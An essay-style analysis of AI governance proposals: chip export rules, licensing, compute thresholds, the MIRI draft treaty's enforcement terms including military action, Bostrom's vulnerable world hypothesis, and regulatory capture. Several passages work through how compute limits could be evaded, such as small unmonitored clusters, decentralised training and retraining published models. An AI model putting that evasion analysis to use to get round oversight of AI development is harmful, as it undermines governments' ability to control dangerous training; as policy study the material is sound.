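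His defence also leaves out much of what Plan A would regulate. It covers only the chip rules, consumer hardware and open-weight models. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, quotes a passage in which governments confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones and let production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. Those limits are generous by today's standards, but a national quota for robots goes further than auditing chip factories.

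### What American law already requires

Alexander also argued that the United States had already adopted much of this without anyone complaining. He listed five chip controls, then revealed that the Trump administration had enacted all of them in January 2026. The official text, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that controls exports. The text contains something close to each of the five controls, two of which share the first row here.

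| Alexander's description | The official rule |
|---|---|
| Identity checks on customers, and on their customers | The exporter confirms that no military or barred user is involved, submits the buyer's checking procedures, and lists remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places |
| No disclosure of trained models' weights without informing the government | A buyer that rents out computing power may not pass weights to undisclosed users or without the agency's authorisation |
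| Certified physical security | The exporter describes the buyer's physical security |
| Laboratory tests of all chips | An independent American laboratory reviews every shipment, but may test only a sample |

The main difference is that the rule's conditions apply only to sales of certain chips, up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, to buyers in China and Macau. A company selling the same chips to a data centre in Texas doesn't have to meet them. The rule loosened the controls, since before January the agency presumed that it would refuse such sales and now it considers them case by case. The agency expected about 100 extra applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of paperwork.

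Nobody called the rule Orwellian, partly because it let companies sell more. The rule shows that officials consider these checks practical enough to rely on when the customer is in China, which is evidence for Plan A's first two steps. It doesn't show whether foreign inspectors could work inside American data centres.

Another rule depends on where the buyer is headquartered instead of where the chips are going. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the branch receiving them is in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters of this in its May 2026 *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. The licence requirement for sales doesn't by itself stop a Chinese developer from renting chips in a foreign company's data centre.

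A government can police rentals only if cloud companies know who their large customers are and how much computing they use. Plan A would require the same information about everyone who trains a large model, including Americans. No American chip rule currently limits the size of the models that American companies may train in the United States.

### Licensing

A government can control who gets AI chips without licensing what developers do with them, or adopt licensing without controlling chips.

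Altman asked for licensing in May 2023, and that September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license developers of advanced models. Congress didn't enact their proposal. Biden's executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Andreessen's warning about a cartel fits licensing better than chip inspections, because start-ups often can't afford the lawyers that large companies can. Requiring licenses only for training runs above a compute threshold would partly solve this, since a company that can afford such a run can probably afford a lawyer. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 70 million hours on an H100, which comes to about $140 million at an illustrative rent of $2 an hour.

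The United States has a murkier system in 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten, the government temporarily banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism, and allowed it back after Anthropic promised more safeguards. Companies now seem to hold back their most capable models "voluntarily" until they can satisfy officials about cybersecurity. This works much like licensing, except that no law sets out what a developer must prove. It could easily be worse for a small company than the licensing Andreessen opposed, because applicants at least know how to pass when the standard is written down.

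### Banning superintelligence instead of data centres

Some campaigners for strict controls think data centres are the wrong thing to ban. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour write that ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, opposes a ban on new data centres in the United States because companies could build abroad, use the data centres they already have, or put the money into better algorithms. They add that America would be giving up an economic and military advantage in the hope that China would do the same.

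Leahy and Alfour want every country to prohibit superintelligence and to monitor what they call its precursors, including compute and today's AI systems. The international rules would take effect only once enough countries had joined, so no country would have to go first. Countries that broke them would face export controls, sanctions or trade embargoes. Leahy and Alfour also say that states have a legitimate right of self-defence against a country pursuing superintelligence, which again raises the possibility of force that Andreessen objected to in Yudkowsky's op-ed.

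This would leave most uses of AI alone, so it would be narrower than a ban on data centres. But a law against superintelligence has to stop a project before superintelligence exists, so inspectors would need some earlier sign. The size of the training run is the easiest one to measure.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty drafted at Yudkowsky's institute, would limit the number of operations in a training run and check compliance by tracking chips and how their owners use them. It would also outlaw research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Counting chips would not help enforce that ban, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard.

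## Could such limits stay narrow?

Andreessen could grant that registering chip factories is harmless and still object that the rules wouldn't stop there. In 2023 his evidence was social media, but part of the history of chip rules now supports him as well. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that both ran very fast and exchanged data with one another very quickly. Nvidia kept selling to China by offering versions with slower data exchange. A year later officials dropped the data-exchange criterion, and the new rule covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card that gamers bought for about $1,600.

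Within twelve months, an export rule about supercomputers had expanded to cover a gaming card. One Astral Codex Ten reader expects Plan A's limit to expand even further. Chipmakers would design a chip just below the limit, that chip would become the cheapest way to train AI, and officials tired of the chase would redefine the limit to cover almost every computer. The export rule never went that far. Americans could still buy the card without telling anyone, and in January 2026 officials loosened the controls on much more powerful chips, which is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's claim that the slippery slope is inevitable.

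### Better algorithms

Algorithms are harder to limit than chips. An official can test a new chip, but a better algorithm lets people do more with the chips they already own. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year.

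The limits would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. GPT-4's training run needed about 1,600 chip-years, so 16 chips would have taken about a century to complete it with 2023 methods. That time falls quickly if training becomes more efficient at the estimated rate.

| Years of progress | Chip-years needed to match GPT-4 | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,600 | 100 years |
| 2 | 178 | 11 years |
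| 4 | 20 | 15 months |
| 5 | 6.6 | 5 months |

The time needed to train a GPT-4-level model on sixteen chips falls to one year after about 4.2 years of progress, which means mid-2027 if the count starts at GPT-4's release. By the end of 2029, a single H100 would be enough to train one in a year. A model that took a hundred times as much compute as GPT-4 would need another 4.2 years of progress before the same sixteen chips could train it in a year.

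The real pace could be much faster or slower. Researchers measured the threefold rate by how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to what makes a model dangerous. Some of the efficiency gains may also appear only in very large runs and do little for a small cluster. But progress comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute required about sevenfold by itself.

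Another Astral Codex Ten reader doubts that this matters, since anything people train at home will be much weaker than the AIs in large data centres by then. That may be true of hacking, if defenders use the stronger AIs, but the argument is less reassuring for biological weapons, where an attacker needs to succeed only once.

A government could keep up by cutting its threshold by two-thirds every year. A licensing rule might start at 10²⁶ operations, a run that would cost about $140 million in rented H100s. Four years later, the threshold would be about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost $1.7 million at the same rent. A rule that officials wrote for a few giant companies would by then apply to start-ups and some university departments.

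Scher and his colleagues' treaty also bans research, to stop the algorithms from improving. Without a ban, they write, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They aren't sure that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. They come close to conceding Andreessen's argument, because they agree that limits on large clusters alone would eventually fail. They avoid his conclusion by restricting what scientists may study.

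Plan A relies more on timing. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary, the plan assumes that untrackable compute won't become feasible for ten years. The delay it proposes is about that long, which leaves little margin.

### Home computers and scattered chips

Someone who could link enough ordinary machines over the internet would not need a data centre. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that the largest decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and that even this run used specialised AI chips in different places. The Plan A team estimates that a frontier run on ordinary machines would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers.

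The estimate for phones and computers is reassuring because it means hundreds of millions of machines, perhaps ten times as many as in the largest networks of hijacked computers that criminals have assembled. The 0.1 per cent figure is less reassuring, because the frontier keeps moving. If a frontier run takes 10²⁷ operations, a thousandth of that is 10²⁴, the level above which Scher's treaty would ban training altogether. If scattered runs quadrupled in size relative to the frontier each year, they would catch up in five years.

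Plan A does cover consumer devices. If production looked likely to reach about twice its present level, governments would either cap it and let companies trade permits, or make companies redesign the chips so they couldn't train AI. Alexander expects consumer computing power to reach that level in the mid-2030s even without an AI-driven boom. He argues that nobody would need a licence for a laptop, and that buyers might pay a tax for a while.

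The redesign alarmed some of his readers more than the tax did. One reader already avoids Nvidia's graphics cards because the company built a limit on cryptocurrency mining into some of them. The history of that limit counts against the idea. Nvidia introduced it in 2021 and within weeks accidentally released software that disabled it. By the next year, miners had found a way around it.

Graphics and AI both require enormous numbers of multiplications, so it's hard to make a chip that is good at one and useless at the other. Other readers replied that AI chips are still much better at training, and that laws draw arbitrary lines all the time. They are right about today's chips, but the provision would take effect only when home machines, taken together, had become powerful enough to matter.

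### Open-weight models

After 2030, Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models. Alexander counts this as a loss of freedom but not as surveillance, since nobody would search private computers for the old models. He also wonders whether companies would still be releasing open models by then. The latest ones cost more than $100 million to train, and a company that spent $10 billion on one in 2030 might not give it away.

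He's right about surveillance as long as the models people already have are safe enough to leave alone. Scher and his colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models above their training limit, and accept that nobody can stop people from running the ones that developers have published. They would instead forbid anyone to retrain an old model using more than 10²³ operations. By their figures, sixteen H100s could do that much in about ten weeks, and nobody would inspect so few chips. To catch a determined group, the police would need informers or searches.

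Plan A would make companies publish their algorithms instead of their models, so that anyone with enough compute could build a comparable AI. The team predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Alexander is less hopeful, because a government could adopt the ban without the publishing requirement, or order foreign companies to block its citizens. Published algorithms would also help anyone with a hidden cluster, so this safeguard against concentrated power would make the limit on chips harder to enforce.

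### The strictest proposals

Yudkowsky went further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares. The book's website responds to the objection *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* with an answer that begins "Yes". Under the proposal, it would be illegal for a person to own more than about eight H100s without monitoring. Nine would cost at least $270,000, so very few people would have to give anything up. Elsewhere on the site, *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that tracking such specialised chips would have few side effects.

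The argument for a low limit is that if it's too low, a few people lose interesting projects, and if it's too high, everyone dies. This reasoning is more troubling than the number itself, because it would also favour four chips over eight, and one over four. Andreessen complained about this kind of argument. Something else has to keep the limit from falling further, such as objections from voters who want to keep their computers.

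The draft treaty allows sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total, though its drafters mention that the limit might have to fall to eight. The limit applies to total computing power, and gamers are well under it for now. An RTX 4090, a gaming card, counts as about a third of an H100, so someone could keep 47 of them in one building. But governments would make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100's worth of chips, and they would restrict research into faster ones.

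Governments would also keep track of AI researchers. Officials could interview them, monitor where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. Nobody could teach or publish banned research. Scher's team estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. A ban on better algorithms would have to cover much of the larger group.

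Under Article XII, any member could act against a country or group, inside or outside the treaty, on credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits. The member could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips, or take "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware". It would have to act only as a last resort, keep the action proportionate and explain it publicly, and it couldn't annex territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

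The attacker wouldn't need permission, because the treaty's council would review the strike only afterwards. At first the council would consist of the United States and China, and it would act only by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself. Anyone who trained an unauthorised model above the limit would count as trying to build superintelligence. A country leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and it could still face military action afterwards.

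These terms are the best evidence for Andreessen's fear, and they come from Yudkowsky's own institute. Andreessen predicted a world government, and letting two governments amend a treaty on everyone's behalf is closer to that than to a factory inspection. But he was wrong about "all computers". The drafters also describe their numbers as guesses and admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist.

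### Bostrom and total surveillance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered something close to the world Andreessen feared. He asked what would have happened if people could have made a nuclear bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery. Somebody would have used one, and the police couldn't have stopped everyone who tried.

Bostrom hypothesises that, at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes that nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve its shared problems, and people's motives vary enough that a few would welcome destruction.

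He then describes a remedy for the homemade bomb. Everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, which he deliberately gave an Orwellian name, the "freedom tag". Software looks for signs of bomb-making and alerts human monitors.

Bostrom argues that if the world is vulnerable in this way, stabilising it in general would take far stronger preventive policing and global governance. He thinks nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it's true. He also doesn't recommend handing out the tags. He warns that such a system could help a tyrant, and that building the capacity for it is a risk even if nobody intends to use it.

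Bostrom's main examples are nuclear and biological weapons, but he and Andreessen would probably agree that if one person with a laptop could build a machine that kills everyone, preventing it would require watching everyone. Andreessen concludes that nobody should attempt this, while Bostrom leaves open that it might be necessary. Supporters of chip limits hope to act while building such a machine still takes more than a laptop.

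### Vague definitions

An official who wanted to punish someone could stretch a verbal definition more easily than a count of chips. The draft treaty defines AI so broadly that Scher's team concedes the wording may need refining to exclude spellcheckers. They were wary of a narrower definition because a ban on machine learning alone might push researchers towards another route to superintelligence.

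The treaty's research ban has a similar problem. It exempts work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, unless the work also advances general abilities towards superintelligence. Somebody would have to decide when a better way to train a medical AI would also work for AI in general.

Dwarkesh Patel, a critic of Andreessen's 2023 essay, made the political objection better than Andreessen had. By March 2026 the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company wouldn't drop its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Patel thought the Pentagon was entitled to stop buying from Anthropic but not to threaten the rest of the company's business.

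The designation came from a 2018 law that Congress meant to keep Huawei parts out of military equipment. The Pentagon had also threatened to use a Korean War statute written for steel mills and ammunition factories. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *I'm glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (2026), Patel asked whether anyone wanted to give the same government a law designed for AI. He argued that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" could mean whatever a would-be despot wanted, so officials could call a model manipulative because it criticised their tariffs, or a national security threat because it refused to help with surveillance.

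Patel wants governments to regulate particular destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks (Dwarkesh Podcast, *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, 2026, another transcript of the essay). Andreessen proposed much the same in 2023, and both proposals are weak if the first offence is a catastrophe.

The podcaster Robert Wiblin replied to this line of criticism that supporters of regulation had always cared about how and on what terms a government got involved, and had never simply wanted more government. That's fair, but a later government can change the terms. A numerical limit gives that government less discretion, but the number goes out of date as algorithms improve, so somebody needs the power to change it. Under Scher's treaty, a Director-General could respond to a security risk by immediately changing the training limits, the permitted cluster size and the boundaries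 of banned research. The changes would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China approved them.

### Who would end up with power

Economists call it regulatory capture when an agency comes to serve the industry it should be controlling. Licensing makes this more likely, much as Andreessen predicts in his argument about cartels. The agency needs experts, many of whom have worked for the big companies or hope to, and those companies can help write a test that their rivals fail. Chip limits leave less to argue about, but companies that already have data centres would still benefit if newcomers couldn't build their own.

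Leaving AI unrestricted might concentrate power even more than limits would. Alexander expects the present race to end with one company dominating AI, as Google dominates search, and collecting the income that now goes to the world's workers. Eventually that company's government would take an interest, and the two might merge or fight. Scher and his colleagues think perhaps one to ten people would control a superintelligence built under present conditions.

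Patel expects many companies to keep competing, in which case new rules would mainly give the state power over all of them. If Alexander is right, rules that restrain the leading company would help everyone else. Nobody has good evidence about which of them is right.

But Patel's own calculation shows that competition wouldn't protect people from the state. America has about 100 million surveillance cameras. At the prices he gives, AI could examine a frame from each every ten seconds for about $30 billion a year, and he expects the cost to fall tenfold each year. If the leading companies refused to help, the government could wait about a year and use an open-weight model. None of this requires rules about chips, so Andreessen's open-source future could also turn into a surveillance state.

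The dispute with the Pentagon also complicates the case for keeping AI companies small. Anthropic had some power to refuse because the government wanted its model. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a forum post about the later ban on Anthropic's model, describes that bargaining power as one of the main ways AI might go well, even if governments nationalised the companies. The post considers it less likely to survive after the two disputes. Ten smaller companies would have been harder to coerce together, but the Pentagon would have needed only one of them to agree.
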